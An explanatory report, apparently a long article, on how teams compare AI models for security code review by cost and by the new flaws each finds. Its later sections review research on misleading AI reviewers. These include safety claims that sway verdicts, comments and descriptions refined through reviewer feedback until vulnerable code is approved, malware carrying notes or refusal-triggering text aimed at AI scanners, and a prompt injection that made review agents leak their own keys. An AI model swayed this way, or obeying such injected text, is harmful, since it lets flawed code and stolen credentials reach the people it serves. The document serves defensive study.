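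In June 2026, Cloudflare wrote that some developers had built their systems tightly around one model, then lost access to it or seen a more capable one overtake it. It advised keeping prompts, records and checks separate from any particular model, so that a team can change models without rebuilding the harness.

A replacement model may behave differently from the original. SonicWall can switch models by editing one line, but even moving to a newer version of Claude Sonnet changed the mix of false alarms. In Cloudflare's harness, hunters can create extra tasks for suspicious code outside their assignment. These made up between almost none and about a fifth of all tasks, depending on the model. A team that wants a backup model should therefore test it on known flaws in advance and adjust its prompts and thresholds.

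## Measuring what an extra model adds

A team that already reviews its code with one model can spend extra money on a model from a second vendor, another run of the first model, a better prompt, better tools or more reasoning effort. A fair test gives each option the same budget and counts what each one adds. Comparing two models with one doesn't show whether the second vendor was a good choice, because two reviews usually find more problems than one, whoever makes the models.

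### Counting only new flaws

Let $A$ be the set of confirmed flaws that the current setup finds, and $B$ the set that an added review finds. The *marginal gain* of the added review is the number of flaws in $B$ that are not in $A$. A team can divide this by either of its two main costs:

$$\text{gain per dollar} = \frac{|B \setminus A|}{C}, \qquad \text{gain per hour} = \frac{|B \setminus A|}{H}$$

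$C$ is the price of the added review, and $H$ is the number of hours people spend checking its findings, including false alarms. A better prompt or a higher effort setting replaces the old review instead of adding to it, so its gain is the change in the number of flaws found and its cost is the change in price.

Counting unconfirmed findings can inflate the measured gain from an extra model several times over. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that turns past vulnerability fixes into rules for finding similar flaws. The system reported 2,933 findings in 14 programs but obtained evidence from running the code, such as a crash, for only 644. Some of the others may be real flaws that the system couldn't test. A team therefore has to decide in advance what counts as confirmation and apply the same standard to every option it compares.

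The result of a comparison may also depend on the budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), a study of language models in general, found that both the ranking of models and how well they complemented one another changed with the amount of text each could generate.

### What single-model scores leave out

Ubl and Dodds (2026), in *DeepsecBench*, published one of the more detailed price comparisons. They took 50 files from an open-source project as it stood just before its developers fixed a large number of vulnerabilities, and compiled a list of 231 flaws that people had judged to be real. They then tested 25 combinations of model and effort setting, ran each three times and reported the median. The score combines recall $R$ and precision $P$:

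$$F_2 = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

This formula gives recall twice the weight of precision. Ubl and Dodds chose it because a missed flaw stays in the code, while a false alarm doesn't make the code less secure.

| Model and effort | Known flaws found | Precision | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 71 | 96.3% | 35.6 | $55.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 49 | 94.3% | 25.1 | $17.95 |
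| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 65 | 88.0% | 32.6 | $127.93 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 57 | 70.5% | 28.4 | $31.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 53 | 81.2% | 26.8 | $24.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 23 | 82.8% | 12.1 | $5.23 |
| Kimi K3, high | 34 | 77.1% | 17.6 | $12.38 |
| GLM-5.2, high | 19 | 53.8% | 9.9 | $51.84 |
| GLM-5.2, medium | 20 | 62.5% | 10.5 | $11.09 |

The best recall was 30.7%, and when recall is this low, false alarms barely affect the score. Opus 5 at medium effort scored 28.4 with a precision of 70.5%, and it would have scored 29.1 with no false alarms. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a model's findings will need.

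The table does show how reasoning effort affected cost and the number of flaws found. Luna found 30 more flaws at extra high effort than at medium, for an additional $19.36, or about 65 cents each. Sol found 22 more with the same change, at about $1.73 each. Opus 5 found eight more when raised to its maximum effort, at about $12 each. GLM-5.2 found one fewer flaw at high effort and cost nearly five times as much.

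The table can't show what a second model would add. Suppose a team already uses Sol at extra high effort, which missed 160 of the 231 flaws, and is considering Opus 5 at medium effort for $31.96. If the two models' misses are independent, Opus should find the same share of those 160 flaws as of the whole list:

$$160 \times \frac{57}{231} \approx 39$$

Each new flaw would then cost about 80 cents. At an error correlation of 0.4, the equation for the joint miss rate gives about 21 new flaws, at roughly $1.50 each. Opus adds nothing if all 57 flaws it found are among the 71 Sol found, and adds 57 if the two sets don't overlap. The published scores are consistent with all of these cases.

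The same money would also pay for six reviews by Luna at medium effort, or one by Sol at medium effort and one by Kimi K3. The value of those options also depends on how much their findings overlap, which can't be calculated from the scores. Even the gain from repeating Sol is unclear, because the total number of different flaws found in three runs can't be calculated from their median. Ubl and Dodds keep the project and its flaws secret so that nobody can train a model on them. They could still let readers calculate the overlaps by publishing a table of which runs found which flaws, with each flaw identified only by a number.

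### Comparing ways to spend the money

More recent work with DeepSec, the open-source harness behind DeepsecBench, allows some of these comparisons. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software, each of which reviewed the same production codebase twice. Together, the 48 runs found 265 distinct flaws, which the researchers confirmed through a review that included running proofs of concept. They also ran four of the models with a minimal prompt instead of the standard one, which is much longer, lists types of vulnerability and explains how to avoid false alarms.

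The table compares the gain from switching to the longer prompt with the gain from a second run that uses it. The second-run figure is the average number of flaws per run minus the number that both runs found.

| Model | Longer prompt: extra flaws | Cost per extra flaw | Second run: new flaws | Cost per new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.5 | $1.31 | 24.5 | $4.42 |
| Composer-2.5 | 19 | $0.71 | 28.5 | $0.70 |
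| GLM-5.1 | 41 | $1.40 | 23.5 | $3.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | $0.01 | 2 | $0.11 |

For three of the four models, the longer prompt was the cheaper way to find more flaws, and for Composer the two options cost about the same. The gain for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance, because two runs with the same minimal prompt found 88 and 72 flaws. The costs are also rough, since some come from actual bills and others are estimates from list prices.

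Adding information to a prompt can reduce the number of flaws a model finds. Galea Curmi and Wilde expanded the longer prompt with a map of how the program's functions call one another. This helped Gemma, the weakest of the four models, but the other three found fewer flaws than with the longer prompt alone, including GLM-5.1, which found 29.5 fewer.

GLM-5.3 found the most flaws in the main comparison, with 160 of the 265 across its two runs. The other 23 entries found the remaining 105. Their published costs add up to about $2,400, or $23 for each flaw that GLM-5.3 had missed. GLM-5.3's second run cost about $2.70 per new flaw.

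Adding another vendor's model may still be worth the money. The $23 is an average over 46 runs, many of which found the same flaws, and no team would buy them all. One run of GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $12 and found about 105 flaws. If at least five of those were new, Luna would have been better value than running GLM-5.3 again.

A test on Windows compares new vendors with repeated runs more directly. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had only the compiled programs, not the source code, and could write up to three million tokens (pieces of text) on each component. A bug counted only if the model's proof of concept crashed Windows again on a fresh machine.

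The researchers then ran the strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, ten more times with various analysis tools and two-thirds of the original budget per run. They also checked which bugs still crashed a version of Windows nine months newer, and the table counts only those.

| Spending | New lasting bugs | Cost | Cost per new bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run of GPT-6 Sol | 46 | $4,318 | $94 |
| Adding the six other models | 24 | about $21,700 | about $900 |
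| Adding ten more runs of GPT-6 Sol instead | at least 76 | about $27,500 | $360 or less |

More runs of Sol therefore found at least two and a half times as many new bugs per dollar as the other six models did on average. But those six differed widely. Claude Opus 5 cost $9,788, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $208 and found 13 lasting bugs. If even one of those 13 was new, DeepSeek was cheaper per new bug than running Sol again.

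Using different tools also helped Sol find more bugs in its extra runs. It averaged 70 bugs per run with Ghidra, a free program for analysing compiled code, compared with 85 with IDA Pro and 87 with Binary Ninja, which are both commercial. Longer runs helped some models far more than others. In the last third of the original budget, Sol found 43 new bugs and Grok 4.7 found one.

### How test sets distort the comparison

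When a benchmark's reference list comes from another tool, a model can lose points for finding real flaws that the tool missed. Snyk's VulnBench JS, the benchmark behind the company's repeated Claude runs, takes its 44 reference flaws from Snyk's own scanner, so the scanner scores 100% by definition, as Snyk acknowledges. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection that wasn't on the list. Snyk now thinks the flaw is probably real, but the scoring still counted it as an error. In another application, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a function that prints the query without sending it to a database. This false alarm lowered the models' scores in the same way.

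*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini) uses 15 patched flaws in Fider, an application for collecting user feedback. Products from XBOW and Aikido originally reported these flaws. The list leaves out any flaw that both products missed, so it can't show whether a new model would find those.

The three researchers work for Hacktron, which sells the review system they tested. GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 15 flaws when run in that system and seven when run in OpenAI's Codex. After the researchers weighted the flaws by severity, the scores were 89% and 49%. A good review system may well make that much difference, but the company selling this one also chose the target and the weights. MatterSec Labs' *The best model depends on who is asking* reports that one model's score can differ by up to 31 points depending on whose priorities set the weights, such as those of a head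 of engineering or a head of security.

Lists that people compile can also contain mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, examined part of EVMBench, a set of 120 contract flaws that OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm. It concluded that four flaws rated "high" severity can't be exploited. One supposed attack relies on a subtraction producing a huge number when the result falls below zero, but the contract's version of the programming language stops the program instead. If a model correctly accepts that code, the benchmark records a miss.

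OpenZeppelin also found that most of EVMBench came from public audits in 2024 and 2025, while some of the models tested on it were trained on data collected as late as August 2025, so the answers may have been in their training data. Memorisation makes it harder to measure what a second model adds, because two models that have memorised the same audit report will both appear to find the flaw, even if only one could have found it in new code.

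Researchers have limited this problem in several ways. Galea Curmi and Wilde used flaws that weren't public at the time. Kim and colleagues compared the dates of Microsoft's fixes with those of each model's training and found that at most 27 of their 248 findings (11%) could reflect a fix the model had seen. In *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), the security company depthfirst removed any test case in which a model cited a flaw's catalogue number or identified the flaw without opening the file that contained it.

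AI judges are another possible source of error. The judge in the Windows study was GPT-6 Sol, which also found the most bugs, and an OpenAI grant supported the work. The researchers gave the judge 30 real crashes with deliberately wrong explanations, and it rejected all 30. It also recognised 48 reports as repeats of ten known bugs. Human reviewers overturned one of its 277 acceptances in the seven-model comparison. These results are strong evidence that this judge was reliable, but it had records of actual crashes to work from. DeepsecBench also uses a model to grade findings outside its list, and application flaws often leave no crash to examine.

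In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, models that checked their own findings discarded about 10% of the real flaws they had found. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of the real flaws it found, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%. Replacing a strict self-check might therefore recover some flaws that a team would otherwise buy a second model to find.

Small test programs can make every option look better than it would be on a real codebase. Snyk's benchmark has ten small JavaScript applications. The best Claude configuration had an F1 score of 75% across all ten, but no configuration exceeded 40% on the largest application, which had fewer than 400 lines in its main files.

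Precision is difficult to measure because a finding outside the reference list may be either a false alarm or a new discovery. depthfirst therefore counts false alarms only in selected files from popular projects. Each file had one known flaw, and nobody reported another in the nine months after the first was fixed. depthfirst then checked unexpected findings by hand, which changed the precision figures by less than five percentage points. Models with higher recall generally had lower precision, partly because they kept searching and reported problems that would matter only under unlikely conditions. depthfirst also tests its own model in this benchmark, using its own harness.

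Measuring the marginal gain avoids part of this problem, because a team can count new confirmed flaws without knowing how many remain. But a large gain can still leave most flaws undiscovered. The seven models searched one version of Windows, and in the nine months after that version's release, Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities in the same components. The models' proofs of concept matched only 58 of those fixes.

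Refusals need a consistent rule too. DeepsecBench leaves out Claude Fable 5 because the model declines security work, while Vals AI's separate security benchmark counts refusals as failures. A team choosing a model should normally count them as failures.

The most useful test is on the team's own code. Vercel, which makes DeepSec, advises users to check every finding themselves and compare the results with what their current process catches. To compare options fairly, the team can spend the same amount on each, merge the reports, and have people check the findings without knowing which model produced them. This test measures gains in finding accidental flaws but doesn't show whether a model would catch deliberate ones.

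### The cost of human checking

Checking findings can cost far more than producing them. In the DeepsecBench example, Opus 5 found 57 known flaws with a precision of 70.5%. If it found no real flaws outside the list of known ones, about 24 of its findings were false alarms. Suppose Sol reported none of the same false alarms, and checking each finding takes half an hour at $100 an hour.

| Overlap with Sol | New flaws | Findings to check | Hours | New flaws per hour | Checking cost |
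|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 39 | 63 | 31.5 | 1.2 | $3,150 |
| Error correlation of 0.4 | 21 | 45 | 22.5 | 0.9 | $2,250 |
| All flaws already found | 0 | 24 | 12 | 0 | $1,200 |

In the first case, checking costs about 100 times as much as the $32 review. More overlap removes real flaws from the list of new findings but leaves the false alarms, so the precision of the remaining findings falls from 62% to 47% to zero. For a team that checks every finding by hand, precision and overlap therefore matter much more than the price of the model.

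A common argument for cheap models leaves out the cost of checking the extra findings. Semgrep suggests that ten runs of an open-source model make financial sense if each costs a tenth as much as a run of a leading model, but this counts only the cost of running the models. The argument is stronger when proofs of concept can remove most false alarms automatically.

Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities in open-source software shows how large the backlog can become. According to Anthropic (2026), its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, had produced 37,966 candidate findings by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and judged 6,009 valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, more than half of them without an outside review, and knew of 629 fixes. Anthropic says human review limits how fast findings can be disclosed.

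As of May, the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. They reviewed about 4,500 more over the next five months, yet the backlog of unreviewed candidates grew from about 21,000 to about 31,600. The comparison is approximate because the May count was for Mythos Preview alone. With such a backlog, another model that searches for flaws would mostly lengthen the queue. A model that correctly rejects false alarms could be more useful, and the team could measure its value in hours saved.

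The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but that figure may not apply to the rest because, as Echo, which ran the three-model panel, pointed out, the findings reviewed by May were probably not a random sample. The figure also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic lowered several of its November totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones. Such duplicates would also make a second model appear to add more than it does.

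Human reviewers also changed many of the severity ratings. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Echo compared the model's ratings with later ones for 27 flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue.

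| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Rating after outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The severity rating changed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and 13 of them were downgraded. Mythos rated one flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model can't easily learn such conditions from source code. A team that weights new flaws by severity when comparing models should use the ratings people assign after checking, because otherwise a model that overstates severity will appear to add more than it does.

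## How an attacker can mislead a reviewing model

A reviewing model reads a program's comments and variable names, while a computer running the program skips the comments and attaches no meaning to the names. The model's harness joins the team's instructions, the code, the comments and the description of the change into one sequence of text, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are material to review. Vendors train models to rank the team's instructions above anything in the material, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), also wrote that the software that runs a program filters out comments early, while current AI has no equivalent step.

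The model would lose useful evidence if it ignored all this text, but it can't check every claim in it either. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) point out in *ALIBI* that doing so would often mean repeating analyses that are too resource-intensive for an ordinary review. The model therefore has to trust some claims made by the same person who wrote the code.

An attacker can exploit this in four ways:

- write text that commands the model, for example to stop reviewing
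- write text that persuades the model the code is safe
- change the code so that it looks different but keeps the flaw
- take over a reviewing agent that can run commands or holds passwords, and use its access

Researchers have studied persuasion the most, and their results seem to conflict.

### How a claim of safety changes the verdict

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested how much a claim about code can change a model's verdict when the code stays the same. They gave six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 repaired files. Each model judged every file under five different prompts, for 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral. The other four hinted that the code might have a flaw, stated that it had a particular type of flaw, hinted that it was secure, or stated that it was free of particular types of flaw. The table gives the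 share of vulnerable files that each model flagged.

| Model | Neutral | Hint of a flaw | Stated flaw | Hint of safety | Stated safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 43.7% | 83.4% | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 93.9% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 79.4% |
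| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 93.7% | 88.8% |

A firm statement that the code was safe lowered every model's rate, although the drop for Opus 4.5 was small enough to be due to chance. A hint that it was safe had a large effect on only two models.

The detection rates under the neutral prompt overstate how well the models detect vulnerabilities, because the models also flagged 68–97% of the repaired files. GPT-4o-mini's answers depended almost entirely on the prompt. It flagged about 97% of both the vulnerable and the repaired files under the neutral prompt, but only 4% of the vulnerable files and 2% of the repaired ones when the prompt said the code was safe.

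Alexopoulos and colleagues also read the explanations for the flags on vulnerable files. Under the neutral prompt, only 54% of Opus 4.5's explanations described the actual vulnerability, so it identified about 52% of the flaws (0.957 × 0.54). When told the code was safe, it flagged fewer files but explained 61.5% of them correctly, so it identified about 55% of the flaws. For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 41% under the neutral prompt and 44% after the claim of safety. The flags these two models dropped after the claim seem to have been mainly ones with incorrect explanations. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, identified the actual flaw in only eight of the 247 files after the same claim.

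In this test the claims were in the prompt, which an attacker normally can't write. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment using only text that a contributor controls. They chose 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects and prepared pull requests that reversed the fixes. They reviewed these with the tools the projects actually use, which were Anthropic's Claude Code for 17 of the vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit for the other 16.

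When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code approved one pull request and CodeRabbit approved three. A bug in CodeRabbit caused all three of its approvals. The researchers reported the bug and are withholding the details. CodeRabbit has acknowledged the report. When the researchers simulated a fix, the tool rejected all three pull requests in every repeat.

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tried fixed templates that appealed to authority, asserted that the change was correct, or misdescribed it. Only one of the 264 tests resulted in approval from a reviewer that had rejected the change with the bare description, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five repeats. Some templates backfired. Claude Code approved one change with the bare description but rejected it when the description claimed a security improvement that the code contradicted.

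Refining the text worked far better. The researchers had a model write a case for each change and rewrite it after every rejection to address the reviewer's objections, without changing the working code. Within ten revisions, the reviewers had approved 32 of the 33 pull requests, including 28 of the 29 they had rejected when given only a bare description. In one CodeRabbit review, a text search meant to confirm that a safeguard existed found matching words in a comment, and the tool dropped its objection.

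When the researchers repeated the reviews of the successful pull requests, Claude Code approved them only 76% of the time and CodeRabbit only 66%. But an attacker needs just one approval, and can test versions on a private copy of the review system for less than $2 per attempt, then submit only the final one to the project.

Two further tests show that the attacks depended on the reviewers' feedback. When the researchers resubmitted the bare versions that the tools had rejected, Claude Code approved them in only 4% of its reviews and CodeRabbit in 8%. The researchers also wrote ten new persuasive versions of each of 17 pull requests that had needed refinement, this time without using any feedback. Seven of the 17 had at least one version approved, but none of those versions passed all five repeat reviews.

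Removing the text reversed the effect. The table gives the number of pull requests that each tool still approved.

| Text the reviewer received | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| All the refined text | 17 | 15 |
| No description | 5 | 11 |
| No description, commit message or comments | 1 | 3 |

The four approvals left in the last row had also passed with a bare description. Removing the description had much less effect on CodeRabbit, because much of the persuasion came from the commit messages and comments.

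### Why the comment studies disagree

A larger experiment found almost no effect from misleading comments. Thornton (2026) gave eight models 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability. The models reviewed each program without comments and again with comments falsely claiming, for example, that someone had already approved the code. The main experiment had 9,366 trials, and tests of defences brought the total to 14,012. The paper, *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers*, is titled *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* in its full text.

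The false comments changed the models' detection rates by between −4 and +5 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With the standard prompt, the five commercial models missed 14 flaws that they had found in the bare code and found 13 that they had missed. The three open models missed 34 that they had found and newly found 40. Random variation between runs could produce a similar pattern.

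Thornton counts 28 induced misses by the commercial models across three prompts. Because each case was run only once, the results don't show how many of these misses the comments caused. The experiment could reliably have detected a ten-point drop in a model's detection rate but could have missed a drop of five points or less.

This result conflicts less with the bias study than it seems to, because Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that fixed text had little effect on real review tools. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested fixed and refined comments on the same systems, so their results better isolate the difference between the two. They had a model write 125 C and C++ functions that could crash by using an empty memory address. The four detection systems that reviewed these functions all used small or older models, the largest being GPT-4o.

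A single fixed comment made the systems miss 3–17% of the flaws they had detected without it. When an attacking model instead wrote comments in ten styles and refined each one up to five times, the systems missed 91–100%. The most effective style presented the false claim as a security analysis, followed by claims about results from outside tools. Invented test results were the least effective, behind even a plain note. The attack succeeded on every flaw in one system, in which several agents debate whether the code is vulnerable. The agent assigned to defend the code sometimes adopted the false claim and used it to win the debate.

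Telling a model to distrust comments also worked better against fixed text than against comments that attackers refined. In Thornton's experiment, it cut the number of induced misses from 14 to 4. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment, attackers who refined their comments still succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four systems. Against the fourth, their success rate fell from 95.5% to 42.3%.

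Gong, Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of refined text on newer reviewers in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (October 2026). They used 159 known vulnerabilities and counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and a proof-of-concept exploit still worked on it.

| Attack | Reviewers | Attempts per flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comments (Thornton) | Eight models | 1 | Detection changed by −4 to +5 points |
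| Fixed comment (Wu and Nita-Rotaru) | Four systems with small or older models | 1 | 3–17% of detected flaws missed |
| Refined comments (Wu and Nita-Rotaru) | The same four systems | Up to 60 | 91–100% of detected flaws missed |
| Refined comments (Gong and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 | Up to 5 | 1.3% success against each |
| Refined description, commit message and comments (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | Claude Code and CodeRabbit | Up to 11 | 100% and 94% approved |
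| Refined title and description (Gong and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 | Up to 5 | 8.2% and 1.3% success |

Stronger models are a likely reason for the drop in the last row, but the test conditions also changed. Gong and colleagues' reviewers could run the code, while Alexopoulos and colleagues had blocked Claude Code from doing so. The newer reviewers' prompt also told them to inspect every changed part independently and check that the author had resolved earlier objections. The attackers in the newer test could edit only the title and description, not the commit message or comments. The lower limit on attempts doesn't explain the drop, because Alexopoulos and colleagues got all 17 of their Claude Code approvals within five reviews, the same limit that Gong and colleagues set.

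The task also matters, especially whether the model can check a claim against the material it is given. Thornton's programs were mostly 15–60 lines long, and ordinary scanners could detect every flaw in them. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, studied claims that are harder to check. They prepared pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities, with 15 kinds of description for each change. Eight reviewing agents judged 1,062 of these pull requests.

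Agents often caught claims that the change itself contradicted, such as a mention of new tests that weren't there. They were more likely to accept claims about things outside the repository. When a description said that someone had approved the change earlier, or that other software required it, some of the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 had high rejection rates for both kinds of claim.

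A claim in a change's description could override even a fairly strong agent's judgement of the code. GLM-5 did worst when the description claimed earlier approval. Of the changes it accepted with such a claim, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with other descriptions. It could evidently detect most of these problems, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge of the vulnerability.

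The rejection rates are useful for comparing descriptions but not for estimating how often an ordinary attack would succeed. Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that at least one of two cheap models had approved, which made the test harder, and they did not mention security in the reviewers' prompt. An agent can also reject a change for reasons other than security. For flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, Opus 4.7 gave a security reason on only 30% of the pull requests and GPT-5.5 on 20%.

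The same description can also affect models very differently. When descriptions used emotional appeals, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the pull requests, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%. An attacker who knows which model a project uses can choose the text to suit that model.

### Changing the code but keeping the flaw

The newer reviewers that resisted refined text were easier to mislead with revised code. In the main experiment by Gong and colleagues, an attacking model read each of the reviewer's objections and fixed the reported problem but left the vulnerability exploitable. The attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 33 of the 159 vulnerabilities (20.8%) and against GPT-5.5 on 25 (15.7%).

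Ten of these 33 successes were ordinary misses rather than results of manipulation. Sonnet 5 approved them on the first submission, which had a neutral description and no revisions. That leaves 23 cases (14.5%) in which approval followed a revision. Refined comments succeeded on only two vulnerabilities against Sonnet 5, fewer than the neutral first submissions did, so the comments may have made the model more likely to reject the code.

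One successful attack involved a path-traversal flaw, like the one in the `download` handler, in `send`, a package that serves files over the web. The reviewer objected that a request could reach files in a neighbouring directory, and the attacker added the missing check. The reviewer then ran its own tests, confirmed that these requests no longer worked, and approved the change. But the new check examined only the text of the path. The program still followed symbolic links, directory entries that point to files elsewhere, so it could serve a file from outside the permitted directory. The Gradio repair described earlier should prevent this, because it checks the file's true location.

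In a second case, the code ran far too slowly on certain inputs. The reviewer had blamed a complicated search pattern, so the attacker replaced it with simpler steps that were still too slow. The reviewer confirmed that the pattern was gone and approved the change without measuring the new code's speed. In both cases the reviewer's objection was correct and the attacker made a real repair, but the reviewer treated that one repair as proof that the code was safe.

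Detailed feedback makes it easier for an attacker to mislead the reviewing model. When the attacking model received only the reviewer's rejection, it succeeded on 19 vulnerabilities. Adding the location of the problem raised this to 25, and adding the explanation raised it to 33. A team could give less feedback, but honest developers need the same information to fix their mistakes.

Combining revised code with persuasion was much more effective than either alone. When the attacker could revise the code, edit the description and reply to the reviewer, it succeeded on 70 vulnerabilities (44.0%). Adding only the edits to the description or only the replies produced a small increase that could be due to chance. In one combined attack, the attacker protected one route to the flaw and claimed in the description that the same protection covered another. The reviewer accepted this claim without tracing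 the second route.

Gong and colleagues repeated the 33 successful attacks with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, as the reviewer, and it still approved 15 of them.

An attacker can also leave the harmful code unchanged and surround it with harmless code. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on 100 scripts that customers had used for abuse such as phishing. The models detected at least 94% of the scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes, but only 18% of those larger than three megabytes. Many of the large scripts contained standard libraries, with a few malicious lines among thousands of ordinary ones.

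Part of the reason is that some scripts were too long for a model to read in full, so Cloudflare shortened 47 of them. But the models also missed malicious code that they did receive. Large and small scripts differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The scripts were also complete malicious programs rather than flaws that look accidental, so the percentages may not apply to code review.

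### Malware with messages for AI scanners

Attackers already put instructions for AI models into real malware. In late 2025, Koi Security reported a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, that contained an instruction for AI tools to disregard what they knew and treat the code as legitimate. The program itself never used this text. The package imitated a popular add-on for checking code, but it only copied passwords and keys from the developer's computer and sent them to the attacker.

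Koi does not know whether the sentence fooled a scanner, and the package's spread did not depend on it. Another project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm did not remove it and the attacker kept publishing updates. By December 2025, developers had downloaded the package 18,988 times and it was still available, according to The Hacker News (2025). Vulnerability databases listed the earlier version but not the newer ones, so developers who installed the latest version got no warning.

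Cloudflare found a more elaborate attempt in March 2026. Some customers were using its servers to run scripts that disguised internet traffic, and one script included thousands of lines, in several languages, written to convince AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare then added similar notices to the 100 abusive scripts in its test and made 18,400 requests to the seven models.

Adding 20 notices had little effect on average, lowering detection from 68% of the scripts to 67%. One of the cheaper models did much worse, falling from 90% to 67%, but another improved from 65% to 75%. None of the three most capable models did worse. With 1,000 notices, average detection rose to 75%, because several models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud. But at that volume, two of the most capable models sometimes refused to answer or returned garbled text, which an automated system might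 not treat as a warning.

Cloudflare also reports that detection fell to 53% when the notices made up less than 1% of a file, and concludes that subtle notices work best. File size probably explains much of this drop. A few notices make up such a small share mainly when the file is large, and the models did badly on large files even without notices. When Cloudflare grouped the scripts by size, adding 20 notices changed detection by −7 to +5 percentage points.

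Other malware tries to make the model refuse to analyse it. In June 2026, JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* described files containing text on subjects that a model's safety rules forbid it to discuss. The attacker hopes the scanner will stop before it reaches the malicious code. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the files belonged to a campaign called Hades, which mostly targets packages for science and machine learning. The security company Socket has reported another npm package that combined this tactic with prompt injection and large amounts of filler text.

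This tactic only requires the model to refuse the review, not to accept a false claim or follow an instruction, so better safety training won't necessarily help. It succeeds if the harness records the refusal as a review with no findings, the same error described earlier for refusals of legitimate security work. JFrog explains that moving the text to the end of the file would still stop a scanner that submits whole files, because the safety system considers all of the input at once.

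Some commands affect the harness rather than the model. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* describes ordinary software that follows labels in the code it is supposed to check. Developers use such labels to silence false alarms or to mark automatically generated files. In one harness, if a label marking a file as automatically generated appears anywhere in that file's changes, the whole file is left out of the review. An attacker can therefore hide a file by adding the label, without misleading a model, and a better model wouldn't prevent this.

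### Taking over the reviewing agent

Many projects run AI agents inside their build systems, the automated services that test code and prepare it for release. These agents often need a key to pay for the model they use and a token that lets them post comments or change files. An attacker who gets an agent to follow their instructions can misuse the key and token. The submitted code doesn't need to contain a flaw for this to happen, and a correct verdict on the code doesn't prevent it.

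In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack of this kind called Comment and Control. It worked against three agents that run on GitHub's build service: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Only the first is a dedicated security reviewer, but all three read text that outsiders can write.

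According to SecurityWeek, a specially written pull request title could make Anthropic's reviewer run the attacker's commands and collect passwords and keys. The reviewer then revealed them in its security findings or in the build system's log, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them. In Guan's demonstration, the reviewer posted its own Anthropic key as a comment, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

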